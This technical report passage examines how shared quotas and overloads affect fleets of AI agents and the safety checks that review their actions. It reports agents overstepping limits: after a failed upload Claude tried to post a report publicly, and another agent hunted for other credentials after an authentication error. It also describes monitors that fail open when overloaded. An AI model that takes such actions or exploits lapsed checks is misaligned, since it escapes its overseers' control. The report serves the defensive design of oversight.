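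Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Agentic AI* that records of routing decisions could reveal silent downgrades, but that current monitoring frameworks lack such records. Their paper discusses research directions rather than surveying products, and OpenRouter shows that at least some of the necessary data exists. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn and watching the first turns after a switch especially closely.

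The team with ten agents would benefit from recording the model requested, the model that answered, the reason for any switch, and the time. If agent B's failures rise whenever agent A is busy, the team could check whether B was using a weaker model at those times. Without the record, the team would see only that B sometimes makes worse decisions.

### Choosing by the severity of an error

Not every task needs the stronger model. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose in *RADE* that a system consider both how likely an error is and how much damage it would do when choosing a model. Their examples include rewriting a meeting note, where a user can easily correct a mistake, and carrying out an action on a customer's account, where a mistake can do serious damage.

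The same idea gives a simple rule for fallback. Let $p_w$ and $p_s$ be the probabilities that the weaker and stronger models make a serious error, $L$ the cost of that error and $W$ the cost of waiting for the stronger model. Switching is worthwhile if

$$(p_w - p_s)\,L < W$$

Suppose the weaker model makes an error 3 percent of the time and the stronger one 1 percent, and waiting for the stronger model costs $2. If an error in a meeting note costs $5, switching to the weaker model adds 10 cents of expected damage, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the agent should switch. If a wrongly issued refund costs $500, switching adds $10, so the agent should wait.

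Some harms, such as a severe clinical error, can't sensibly be given a price. For these, Abbas and colleagues set a maximum probability that applies no matter how much the system would save by exceeding it. If the probability of harm with the weaker model is above this maximum, the agent has to wait or hand the task to a person.

*RADE* proposes a framework but does not test fallback during an overload. The framework is also harder to apply to agents than to single questions, because the software chooses a model before it knows what action the model will select, which could be reading a file or deleting a database. One solution is to let the weaker model read and draft, but hold back payments, deletions and other irreversible actions until the stronger model returns or a person approves them. Abbas and colleagues recommend a similar separation between writing text and authorising actions.

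A team can make a rougher distinction with existing software. OpenClaw allows each agent to have its own fallback chain, or none. The team could give a chain to the agent that writes documentation and leave the one that publishes releases without a fallback, so that an overload would stop the release agent instead of changing its model.

### Falling back to a fixed rule

A system can also fall back to a fixed value instead of another model. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied pairs of agents that negotiated over a limited supply of resources and then each chose how much to buy. If their combined purchases exceeded the supply of any resource, neither earned anything. When a call hit a rate limit, the software retried it up to ten times with exponential backoff, starting at two seconds and never waiting more than two minutes between tries. The ten waits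 add up to about ten minutes. If an agent still had no valid decision, the software entered a purchase of zero.

This happened 20 times in 3,800 rounds, always with one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, during long periods of rate limiting. Yao and colleagues logged each case and excluded the affected rounds from all their analyses. Qwen 3.6 Plus was not one of the three main models, all of which recovered within the permitted retries. These cases show how fallback can affect a decision, but they are not evidence that one agent's load affected another, because the researchers don't identify whose load caused the shortage.

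The log was essential because a purchase of zero is a valid move in the game. Without it, the researchers could have mistaken an exhausted quota for a poor negotiating strategy. Excluding a round doesn't remove all of its effects, because the agents saw each other's purchases after every round. A partner could have changed its later choices in response to a zero that no model had chosen.

A fixed rule adds no load to another model, and the team can examine it in advance. Whether the rule is safe depends on the task. In this game, an agent that buys nothing can't exceed the supply, but an agent that orders medicine for a hospital could do serious harm by ordering none.

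## Safety checks when capacity runs out

In the negotiation game, the agent's decision came from a fixed rule when no model call succeeded. Systems with safety checks need a similar rule for whether an unreviewed action takes effect, because many checks are themselves model calls and can fail to run for the same reasons as the calls of the agents they review.

### How a check comes to share the agents' resources

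Suppose a second model reviews the riskier commands of the ten coding agents before they run. If the agents make 40 model calls a minute and three in ten lead to a command that needs review, the reviews add 12 calls, for a total of 52 a minute. If the account allows only 50, the checks push the fleet over its quota, and some of the rejected calls will be checks.

When Claude Code sends separate requests to a reviewing model, they count toward token usage on Enterprise plans and API accounts, according to Anthropic. The reviewing model is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whichever model the agent uses. Anthropic tracks server capacity separately for each model, so agents on Claude Fable 5.2 may work normally while their safety checks fail because Sonnet 5 is overloaded.

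A shared login can have the same effect. In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.216, every check failed if another session had renewed the login and invalidated the old token. Claude Code then denied every action that needed review until it got a new token. It now renews the token and retries the check once.

A complete outage is less dangerous than a partial one. An agent can't choose a new action without a model call, so when every call fails, there are soon no actions left to review. In a partial outage, the agent's call can succeed while the safety check's call fails. This is more likely when software retries the agent's calls many times but gives each check only one short attempt.

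### What to do when a check gives no answer

Letting the action proceed is called failing open, and blocking it is called failing closed. There are also several options in between:

| Choice | Cost in harm | Cost in lost service | An action it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Any harmful action takes effect | None | Reading a file in the project |
| Block | The task may stop at a bad point | The action doesn't happen | Sending customer data to an outside address |
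| Wait for the check | Small, unless the delay itself does damage | The agent is idle, and the action may be out of date when it runs | Publishing a software release |
| Use a simpler check | Whatever the simpler check misses | Whatever it wrongly blocks | Installing a package, if the team keeps a list of approved ones |
| Ask a person | Whatever a busy person misses | The person's time and the agent's wait | Changing a live database |
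| Allow only a short list of safe actions | Mistakes in the list | Everything else stops | Bringing a robot to a halt |

Whether to proceed or block depends on the action, by the same reasoning as the choice of a fallback model. If $r$ is the probability that the action is harmful and $H$ is the size of the harm, blocking is better when the expected harm $rH$ exceeds the loss from not carrying out the action.

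If a blocked action costs $5 in delay, an agent should be able to run a code formatter that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1,000 of damage, since the expected harm is 10 cents. It should not send out a file that has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a $10,000 leak, because the expected harm is $50. Here $r$ is the probability of harm during the overload, which may be higher than the average.

Some programs fail open without any such comparison. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model and act on its reply. It found that 30 of the systems had places where the program continued with a default when it should have rejected an invalid or missing reply. Many of these places have nothing to do with safety, so the finding doesn't mean that all 30 systems have unsafe checks.

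One of their examples is clearly a safety check. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional feature that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The code allows the call if the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. An overload that made these requests fail would therefore disable the check until it ended. Two later safeguards block an action when a check raises an error, but by then the feature has already turned the failure into an ordinary approval. The check has to fail closed where the failure first appears.

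*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a check that uses a model to look for confidential data in what developers send to coding agents. The check blocks the text if the model takes longer than ten seconds (the default limit), if the call fails, or if the reply is unreadable. The reasoning is that a leak can't be undone, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

That is a good argument for blocking, but ten seconds is a short limit on a shared server. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the median wait for the first token rose to about 60 seconds after a surge, so more than half of checks with a ten-second limit would have timed out. Frequent interruptions can also lead people to turn a check off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that constant permission prompts were pushing engineers at the software company Gusto toward bypassing checks entirely.

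### Claude Code's auto mode

Interactive terminal sessions in Claude Code now default to auto mode, in which a model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Most file reads and most edits in the project folder skip this review, and so do commands the user has specifically approved in advance. The classifier reviews most other commands, including those that use the network.

The review can happen in two ways. Claude Code may send its own requests to the classifier, or Anthropic's server may review the actions as part of the agent's model calls. Anthropic's error guide and its documentation on permission modes describe what follows when either kind of review fails. Both differ from a case in which the classifier works normally and keeps blocking the agent:

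| What happened | Interactive session | Unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier was rate-limited, overloaded, too slow or unreachable | The action doesn't run, and the agent can try again | The same |
| The server's review gave no verdict | The action doesn't run. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, the agent's turn ends | The action doesn't run. After ten such responses in a row, the whole run ends with an error |
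| The classifier blocked 3 actions in a row, or 20 in total | Claude Code goes back to asking the user | The action doesn't run, and the agent keeps working |

The last row applies to unattended runs that have no tool for passing permission requests to someone else. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes such runs as ending after repeated blocks, but they continue according to the current documentation.

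Auto mode therefore fails closed on individual actions, whether or not a person is present. When the classifier is unavailable, the agent receives a message saying so and usually tries again. Each attempt takes another model call and another check, which adds to the load. With server review, Claude Code sometimes waits before returning the denial, to delay the next attempt. Before version 2.1.280, it neither waited nor stopped, so an agent could keep sending actions to a check that wasn't working.

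An unattended run ends after ten missing verdicts but continues after 20 adverse ones, even though repeated blocks are better evidence than missing verdicts that the agent may be pursuing something it shouldn't. But an agent that keeps getting blocked is still under review, and its blocked actions don't run. Ending a run that gets no verdicts also takes load off the server.

In auto mode, the classifier reviews a subagent's finished work before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, this check fails open, and the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work. The subagent's individual actions have already gone through the usual rules, so this is a second review.

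Reads and ordinary edits don't need the classifier, so during an outage an agent can keep changing code but can't run the tests. A user can avoid this by approving the exact test command in advance. Auto mode keeps narrow rules like this but ignores broader ones, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because they would let the agent run almost anything without review. Even a narrow rule carries some risk, because the approved command will run whatever the tests contain, including any edits the agent has made.

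The classifier also illustrates what a simpler check might cost. It works in two stages: a quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and only if the filter flags an action does the model reason about it at length. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
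|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Using the filter alone when capacity runs out would block about 20 times as many harmless actions but miss fewer dangerous ones. A simpler check can therefore be safer if its designers have tuned it to err towards blocking. Anthropic doesn't describe using the filter this way during an overload, and 52 cases are too few to estimate the difference precisely. A smaller model standing in for the classifier might not have this advantage, because smaller models vary in how safe they are.

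### Emergency actions and restricted fallbacks

If a robot is pressing on something or moving at speed when its check fails, cutting off its commands may cause an accident. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a controller for robots whose plans come from a language model. Each action must match a mission signed by an authorised person and pass a separate check for physical safety.

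If the authorisation check is unavailable, the robot cannot take ordinary actions. It can still take a few emergency actions that people authorised in advance: stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a safe position or ask for help. A delivery robot in a hospital could therefore pull over during an outage but could not continue to another ward. The controller permits the emergency actions without calling a model, so they still work when the fleet has used up its quota.

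The list of emergency actions has to suit the machine and its surroundings. Releasing force is right for a gripper that has caught someone's sleeve, but wrong for an arm holding a heavy box above a person. Even "return to a safe position" requires a clear path. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet tested the controller in a simulator or on a real robot, so its emergency actions are reasonable but unproven.

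Airbnb's customer support assistant has more freedom to continue, because it can answer a customer without taking any action. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model chooses tools, decides on actions such as offering a cancellation, and sends difficult cases to human staff. A smaller model then writes the reply. If the first model takes too many steps, makes an invalid tool call or gets inconsistent information, the system gives a cautious reply based on the information it already has.

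This fallback isn't allowed to invent actions or bypass safety routing. A customer who asks for a refund during a fault may get only general information about refunds, which is inconvenient but doesn't move any money. The system also records the cause of every fallback and separates infrastructure failures, such as timeouts, from policy failures, such as a request for which no action is allowed. Different teams handle the two types. A team with coding agents could use the same distinction to tell whether actions were blocked because a check was overloaded or because an agent kept trying forbidden actions.

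The robot can still take a few physical actions that reduce danger, and the support assistant can still talk. Neither ability would much help a coding agent halfway through a database migration, which would need a pre-approved way to restore the old database.

### When stopping does harm

Partway through a task, blocking an action often doesn't leave things as they were, although the argument for failing closed assumes it does. An agent might take a website offline, begin moving its data and then get no verdict on the command that brings the site back. Blocking that command prolongs the outage. An agent might also open a temporary route through a firewall and then be blocked from closing it. One remedy is to review such steps together, along with the command that would undo them, before the first one runs.

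Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a spike in these requests, and that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. The vehicles aren't language-model agents, but like a fleet of agents they share a pool of reviewers.

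SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 of the vehicles stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three robotaxis obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

Waiting was cautious for any single car, but it became dangerous when hundreds waited at once. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, adds that some robotaxis blocked others, so workers might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent. Some stalled cars may not have been waiting for an answer, because traffic was already heavy and Waymo attributes only some of the delays to the backlog.

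Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when it had fewer cars. After the outage, it gave its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which should reduce the number of requests. It also told city officials that it had set up a system to deal with the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how many remote workers it has for each vehicle, so outsiders can't estimate how large a spike in requests the new arrangements could handle.

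Failing open is still unsafe, because a car that drives through a dark junction without a confirmation it needs could hit someone. The safe state depends on where the machine is and on how many others are doing the same thing. For example, a car may be safe if it pulls over to the kerb but not if it stops in a lane.

### Human review as a shared resource

People have a limited capacity too. Suppose each of the ten coding agents needs approval after every ten minutes of work, and a careful review takes two minutes. One person can complete 30 reviews an hour, but agents that never had to wait would ask for 60. The agents end up spending about half their time in the queue, and the person does nothing but review. If $n$ agents each work for $Z$ minutes between requests and a review takes $s$ minutes, the person can keep up without a lasting queue only if

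$$n \le \frac{Z + s}{s}$$

which here gives six agents, and in practice fewer, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. The person can also work faster by reading less. The queue then disappears, but so does most of the benefit of the review.

Anthropic measured something close to this second outcome. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each coding session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that the testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

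The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than a developer on a real project. Those who saw 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for example by approving everything quickly from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for these problems to explain easily, and suggests that routine prompts get little attention. In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably harmless. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, so they seem to pay attention when there are fewer, larger decisions.

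A person is a poor substitute for an overloaded classifier because every session that had lost its automatic check would ask for approval at once. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who often runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them only when needed. If the classifier failed and each session began asking for approval, the engineer would have to switch between several unfamiliar situations while the agents waited. Auto mode blocks the unchecked actions instead, which probably prevents more harm.

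Human review works better when it covers only a few important actions. Before auto mode, the same engineer built a tool in which a small model approved the 90 percent of actions that were routine and sent sensitive ones to a person. In the example above, this would reduce the ten agents' requests from 60 an hour to about six, which would take 12 minutes to review carefully. The engineer still reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before sending them, and a cloud engineer at Gusto reviews each command that touches live infrastructure.

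Claude Code also limits how long an absent reviewer can hold up the rest of an agent's work. In auto mode, if an agent tries to delete something as important as the user's home folder, a terminal session shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody answers in time. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further commands of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

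### When risk and missed detections rise together

A team might estimate the danger of an overload by multiplying two averages: how often agents attempt risky actions, and how often the check misses them. This gives the wrong answer if both get worse at the same time. The following numbers are invented to show why:

| | Normal load | High load | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time | 90% | 10% | |
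| Actions that are risky | 1% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Risky actions that the check misses | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Risky actions that get through, as a share of all actions | 0.05% | 2% | 0.245% |

Multiplying the averages gives 1.3% × 9.5%, or about 0.12 percent. The true figure is twice as high. It comes from working out each load level separately and then averaging:

$$0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.04 \times 0.50 = 0.00245$$

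More than 80 percent of the risky actions that get through do so in the busiest tenth of the time.

The gap is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If $R$ is the rate of risky actions and $M$ the rate of missed detections at a given moment, then

$$E[RM] = E[R]\,E[M] + \operatorname{Cov}(R, M)$$

With two load levels, the covariance is the product of the two shares of time and the two increases:

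$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times (0.04 - 0.01) \times (0.50 - 0.05) \approx 0.0012$$

Adding the covariance to the 0.12 percent from the averages gives 0.245 percent. The covariance would be zero if either rate stayed the same under load.

The calculation assumes that agents act at the same rate under high load as at other times. If they act three times as often under high load, a quarter of all actions happen during those periods, and the share of actions that are risky and get through rises to about 0.54 percent. If agents spend most of those periods waiting, they take fewer actions then and the share falls.

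Much also depends on why the check misses more risky actions at high load. Suppose its answers are as accurate as before, but it gives none for about 47 percent of actions. If it fails open, it misses 50 percent of risky actions, as in the table. If it fails closed, the share of all actions that are risky and get through falls from 0.245 percent to about 0.06 percent, even if the agents resend each blocked action until they get a verdict. However, nearly half of the reviewed actions in the busy period then don't run at the first attempt.

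A team can read the share of time at high load from its own usage records. Nobody has measured the other inputs at each level of load in a live fleet: how often agents attempt risky actions and how often checks miss them. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't break down its figures for missed actions by server load.

Some evidence suggests that failures can prompt agents to take risky actions. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. Anthropic's engineers describe another case from the company's records, in which an agent got an authentication error and began searching the machine for other credentials. Neither account attributes the original failure to load, and two incidents can't show how much failures increase the rate of risky actions.

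The design of a safety check probably affects missed detections more than any change in the reviewing model's judgement under load. Batch size rarely changed safety answers in Kadadekar's tests of small models, whereas this example assumes that missed detections rise from 5 to 50 percent. But a check like the one in Gemini CLI misses every risky action for which its request fails.

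## Reserving capacity and testing for coupling

A team can limit coupling by dividing a shared resource before its agents compete for it. However the team divides it, some capacity will sit idle or the agents will still share something, so the team also needs to test how much one agent still affects another.

### Four ways to divide a quota

If the account allows 50 calls a minute and the ten agents have equal fixed shares, each may make five calls a minute, so agent A can exhaust only its own share. However, if only four agents are active, they can make only 20 calls a minute, and the other 30 go unused. Limits on individual agents protect the others only if they add up to no more than the whole quota. If the team caps each agent at ten calls a minute, five busy agents can still use all 50. Fixed shares of calls also don't limit tokens, so an agent that sends five very long prompts can use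 up the account's token limit.

Borrowable shares let busy agents use capacity that others leave idle. AgentRM, by She, has separate queues for users' messages, subagents' tasks and background work, and it lends idle capacity from the higher queues to the lower ones. The lender may have to wait to get its share back. The wait is short with a call quota, because a limit of 50 calls a minute yields a new permit every 1.2 seconds, but memory is much harder to take back.

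A priority queue serves the most important waiting call first and has no shares. Unlike fixed shares, separate accounts also keep logins and suspensions separate.

| Arrangement | Coupling it removes | Capacity it leaves idle | What the agents still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | One agent using up another's calls | Every unused share | Account, model server and machine |
| Borrowable shares | The same, apart from short waits | None while any agent has work | Account, model server and machine |
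| Priority queue | Less important calls delaying more important ones | None while any agent has work | Everything, and low-ranked agents may get nothing |
| Separate accounts | Exhausted quotas, lockouts and suspensions | Every unused quota | The provider's servers and the team's machine |

Providers also sell some separation between customers on their servers. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, list tiers that range from GPUs dedicated to one customer, through reserved throughput and priority processing, to discounted batch service. Dedicated GPUs keep out other customers' load, but agents sharing a dedicated server can still evict each other's cache entries.

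Running agents on separate machines also leaves some resources shared. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, so one agent's build could not use up another's memory, but all 1,000 shared one database, one code repository and one gateway to the model.

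### A reserve for safety checks

Suppose every action takes one call by the agent and $r$ calls by safety checks. At $a$ actions a minute, the fleet makes $a(1 + r)$ calls, which can't exceed the quota $C$, so

$$a \le \frac{C}{1 + r}$$

If every action needs a check, 50 calls a minute support 25 actions, and the team should reserve the other 25 calls for checks. Without a reserve, the agents might use 40 calls for actions, leaving only ten for checks, and 30 actions would go unchecked. If only three in ten actions need a check, 50 calls support about 38 actions, with about 12 calls reserved for checks.

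Checks with several stages need a larger reserve. If a quick filter sends one action in ten to a slower model, $r$ is 1.1 and the limit falls just below 24. If tokens run out before calls, the same calculation works with tokens. If an agent's call uses 20,000 counted tokens and its check uses 5,000, each checked action uses 25,000, so a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute supports 20 checked actions a minute.

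A reserve based on the average $r$ can be too small when the agents need the most checks. Suppose errors lead the agents to try more unusual commands, and the share of actions that need checking rises from three in ten to six in ten. The 38 actions then need 23 checks, twice the reserve, and half of those checks get no answer. A reserve sized for the higher rate would prevent this, but it would limit the fleet to 31 actions a minute even in quiet periods. In the project that Martin describes, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. A fleet under that rule has a steadier $r$, because unusual commands need no more checks than ordinary ones.

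Putting checks at the front of a priority queue wastes less capacity than reserving some for them. Checks can't crowd out the agents for long, because each check follows from an agent's action, and waiting agents take fewer actions. Priority doesn't help a check that arrives after the agents have used up the minute's tokens, so a team might combine priority with a small reserve. Either method needs a program that handles all the calls, because the provider counts checks and agents' calls the same way. If the checks use a model with its own quota, the reserve has to come from that quota.

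### Starvation and ageing

Suppose the agent that writes documentation ranks last and the other nine want all 50 calls a minute. The documentation agent then makes no calls for as long as the others stay busy, an outcome known as starvation. Long waits begin well before that point. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving*, approximate the average waits in a queue with two ranks. If $\rho$ is the share of capacity in use, their formulas give

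$$\frac{\text{wait of low-ranked requests}}{\text{wait of high-ranked requests}} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho}$$

Low-ranked requests wait twice as long at 50 percent load, 10 times as long at 90 percent, and 50 times as long at 98 percent.

Ageing prevents starvation by raising a request's rank as it waits. *Chimera* (2026) counts how many consecutive scheduling rounds have skipped a request. Once the count exceeds a threshold, the request moves ahead of all ordinary ones, and it returns to its usual rank after a set number of rounds.

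In a long overload, ageing can also move most low-ranked requests to the front, leaving important ones to wait behind them. Zhang, Che and colleagues designed a scheduler that serves requests with short expected answers first. To limit this problem, it allows only one promotion for every $k$ short requests it admits. With $k = 9$, old requests get at most one place in ten while short ones are waiting. In simulations, some of them based on a Microsoft request log, this greatly reduced the longest waits for long requests and kept much of the low average wait. Any ageing rule should exclude the capacity reserved for safety checks, or an old documentation call could take a check's place.

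Rules for single requests can still neglect an agent, because its delays add up. If ageing takes effect after 30 seconds, an agent that makes 40 calls in sequence can lose almost 20 minutes without a single promotion. Lee and colleagues instead measure each agent's slowdown over its whole session:

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{shared}} + T_{\text{queue}}}{T_{\text{alone}}}$$

An agent's slowdown $S$ is the time its model calls take on a shared server, including waits, divided by the time they would take on an idle one. Suppose B's calls take 10 minutes alone and 25 minutes beside A, so $S = 2.5$. Some of this slowdown is unavoidable, because B should need 20 minutes if A is busy throughout and the two share the server equally. Dividing 25 by 20 gives a normalised slowdown of 1.25, and any value above 1 means that B received less than an equal share.

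This measure can reveal starvation that averages hide. Lee and colleagues tested a scheduler that keeps agents' caches in memory while their tools run. On one set of recorded sessions, it completed up to 3.5 times as much work as a scheduler that served requests in order of arrival. But the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown, the level that only the most delayed 1 percent of agents exceed, rose from 3.5 to 25.5 because agents without a place in memory had to wait for those that had one. Their own system, Duru, serves the agents with the highest normalised slowdown first and sometimes admits one when memory is already full. It reduced the 99th percentile by an average of 44.4 percent and completed between 92 and 127 percent as much work as the leading systems.

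### The Stanford scheduling proxy

A team that buys model calls can choose which of its own calls to send next, even though it can't change the provider's scheduler. *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, a student project by Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De for a Stanford course, describes a proxy they built to do this for agents that send several calls in parallel and need all the replies before they can continue. If a session has $n$ calls outstanding, each gets priority $1/n$. Five parallel calls therefore start at 0.2, and the last to finish reaches 1 because it is the only call still holding up the session.

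Each test session made 11 calls: a plan, five parallel analyses, a draft, three parallel reviews and a final version. Thirty sessions ran together, with real calls to the small model GPT-4.1 nano but artificially low limits. The table shows the average time per session in seconds:

| Scarcer resource | Arrival of sessions | Separate retries with backoff and jitter | Queue in order of arrival | Priority $1/n$ |
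|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests (20 a minute) | Steady | 745 | 729 | 479 |
| Requests (20 a minute) | In bursts | 601 | 648 | 421 |
| Tokens (40,000 a minute) | Steady | 897 | 826 | 647 |
| Tokens (40,000 a minute) | In bursts | 870 | 720 | 594 |

The priority rule was 18 to 35 percent faster than the plain queue. The table also compares a central queue with clients that retry with jitter, which the HiveMind tests did not. The plain queue was faster than these clients in three settings and slower in one, so most of the proxy's advantage came from ordering the calls rather than centralising them. When requests were scarce, however, separate retries caused about 1,800 rejected attempts, compared with about 300 with a queue.

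The slowest sessions gained much less. In the first setting, the average time fell by 34 percent, but 95 percent of sessions had finished by 828 seconds with the priority rule and 831 with the plain queue. In the last setting, the priority rule took longer to reach that point, at 1,000 seconds against 954. The rule doesn't raise a session's priority the longer it waits, so a session with five parallel calls can keep losing its turn to sessions with one.

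Yalcinkaya and colleagues also tried skipping any call too large for the remaining token quota. When tokens were scarce and arrivals steady, this made sessions 44 percent slower than under the basic rule. The proxy overestimated token use by about 31 percent, so it often skipped planning calls that would have fitted and that the rest of the session depended on.

The priority rule helped less under the account's actual OpenAI limits of 5,000 requests and 2 million tokens a minute. With 200 sessions, it was 15 percent faster than the plain queue when sessions arrived in bursts and 9 percent faster when one arrived every tenth of a second. When one arrived every quarter of a second, it was 5 percent slower, because few calls were waiting. The tests under artificial limits ran each combination only once, so the gains of a third are more reliable than differences of a few percent.

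### Running one agent alone and beside another

To measure what coupling remains after such changes, a team can carry out the comparison described earlier, of agent B alone and beside agent A, as follows:

1. Choose tasks that B completes sometimes but not always. Fix the model versions, instructions, tools, time limits and retry settings.
2. Record A's model calls and commands, and replay them at a chosen rate. A live agent would slow down as contention grew, so its load would change from run to run.
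3. Run B alone, then beside A at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 calls a minute. Start every run with fresh copies of the files.
4. Repeat each condition many times, in random order and at different times of day.
5. Repeat the harmful conditions with A on its own account, and then with A on its own machine. If the effect disappears after one of these changes, the resource that A no longer shares probably caused it.

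The test needs several load levels because coupling often appears only above a threshold. If B makes 10 calls a minute and the account allows 50, A may have no effect on B at 30 calls a minute and a severe effect at 50. After the highest level, the team should stop A and keep B running for a while. If B stays slow, the overload is sustaining itself.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Task success | Test the finished work, whatever the agent reports |
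| Rejected calls | Count every attempt, including those that software retries automatically |
| Delay | Separate waiting time, model time and tool time |
| Model actually used | Take the name from the reply |
| Cut-off replies | Save the reason each reply ended |
| Repeated actions | Look in the service's own records |
| Unanswered safety checks | Note whether the action went ahead |

Rare events need many trials: if none of 100 actions goes unchecked, the true rate could still be about 3 percent.

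A team that hosts its own model can measure delay without some of the solo runs. Lee and colleagues measured how long an idle server takes to handle prompts and caches of different sizes, then used these times to estimate how long a session's calls would have taken alone. On recorded sessions, the estimates were off by less than 2 percent on average. This method compares the same calls with and without contention, whereas an agent that repeats a task may make different calls each time.

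### Chance variation and provider outages

B may also fail more often beside A by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature on 500 coding tasks, with ten identical runs of each. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved between 21.4 and 26.4 percent of the tasks, depending on the run. A team that got the higher score with B alone and the lower one with B beside A would wrongly attribute the five-point drop to A.

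Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve this, since the same model and software still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed in a single phrase. One run then searched a particular file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues list batching among the causes of such differences, so A's load may add to the variation.

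The remedy is to repeat the runs. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between identical runs, the number of runs needed in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is about

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs in each condition, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Each run covers 500 tasks, so even the 2-point test takes 4,500 attempts per condition. A team with 20 similar tasks would see a standard deviation about five times as large, and could detect only differences of 10 points or more with nine runs.

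*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against borrowing such figures and advises teams to estimate the spread for their own tasks. In a coupling test, they should estimate it separately with and without A, because contention may make B's results less consistent. They should also calculate the spread between whole runs, because one shortage can make several tasks in a run fail together, and treating each task as independent would overstate the evidence.

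More runs won't remove the effect of a provider outage that happens to coincide with A's activity. A copy of B can help, if it works on the same tasks at the same time but has its own account and machine. An outage affects both B and the copy, whereas A's use of the quota or machine affects only B. If $F$ is a failure rate, the estimate of coupling is

$$\big(F_{\text{B, with A}} - F_{\text{B, without A}}\big) - \big(F_{\text{copy, with A}} - F_{\text{copy, without A}}\big)$$

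Suppose B's failure rate is 10 percent without A and 30 percent with it, while the copy's rises from 10 to 22 percent. The general trouble accounts for 12 points of B's 20-point increase, and coupling accounts for the other 8. The copy still uses the provider's model servers, so this method misses any effect A has through them. Switching A on and off at random times also helps avoid mistaking an outage for coupling, since an outage is unlikely to follow the same schedule.

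### Tracing a failure in the logs

A test can show that coupling exists, but explaining a particular failure takes records from every agent, with synchronised clocks and storage outside the agents' containers. The following fields would let an investigator connect B's failure to A's load:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Agent, task and session | Assigns each call to an agent |
| Call number, attempt number and parent call | Identifies retries and subagents' calls |
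| Times when the call was ready, sent, first answered and finished | Locates the delay |
| Account and a code for the key (never the key itself) | Shows which agents shared a quota or login |
| Input, cached and output tokens, and quota remaining | Shows who used the quota |
| Status code, error code and retry-after time | Separates a full quota from a spending limit or server fault |
| Model requested, model used and reason the reply ended | Reveals fallback and cut-off replies |
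| Machine, container, peak memory and killed processes | Reveals contention between tools |
| Idempotency key | Links repeated actions |
| Safety check, its verdict and whether the action ran | Reveals unchecked actions |

A central proxy can record many of these. The one Yalcinkaya and colleagues built already links each call to a session and replaces its token estimates with the provider's counts.

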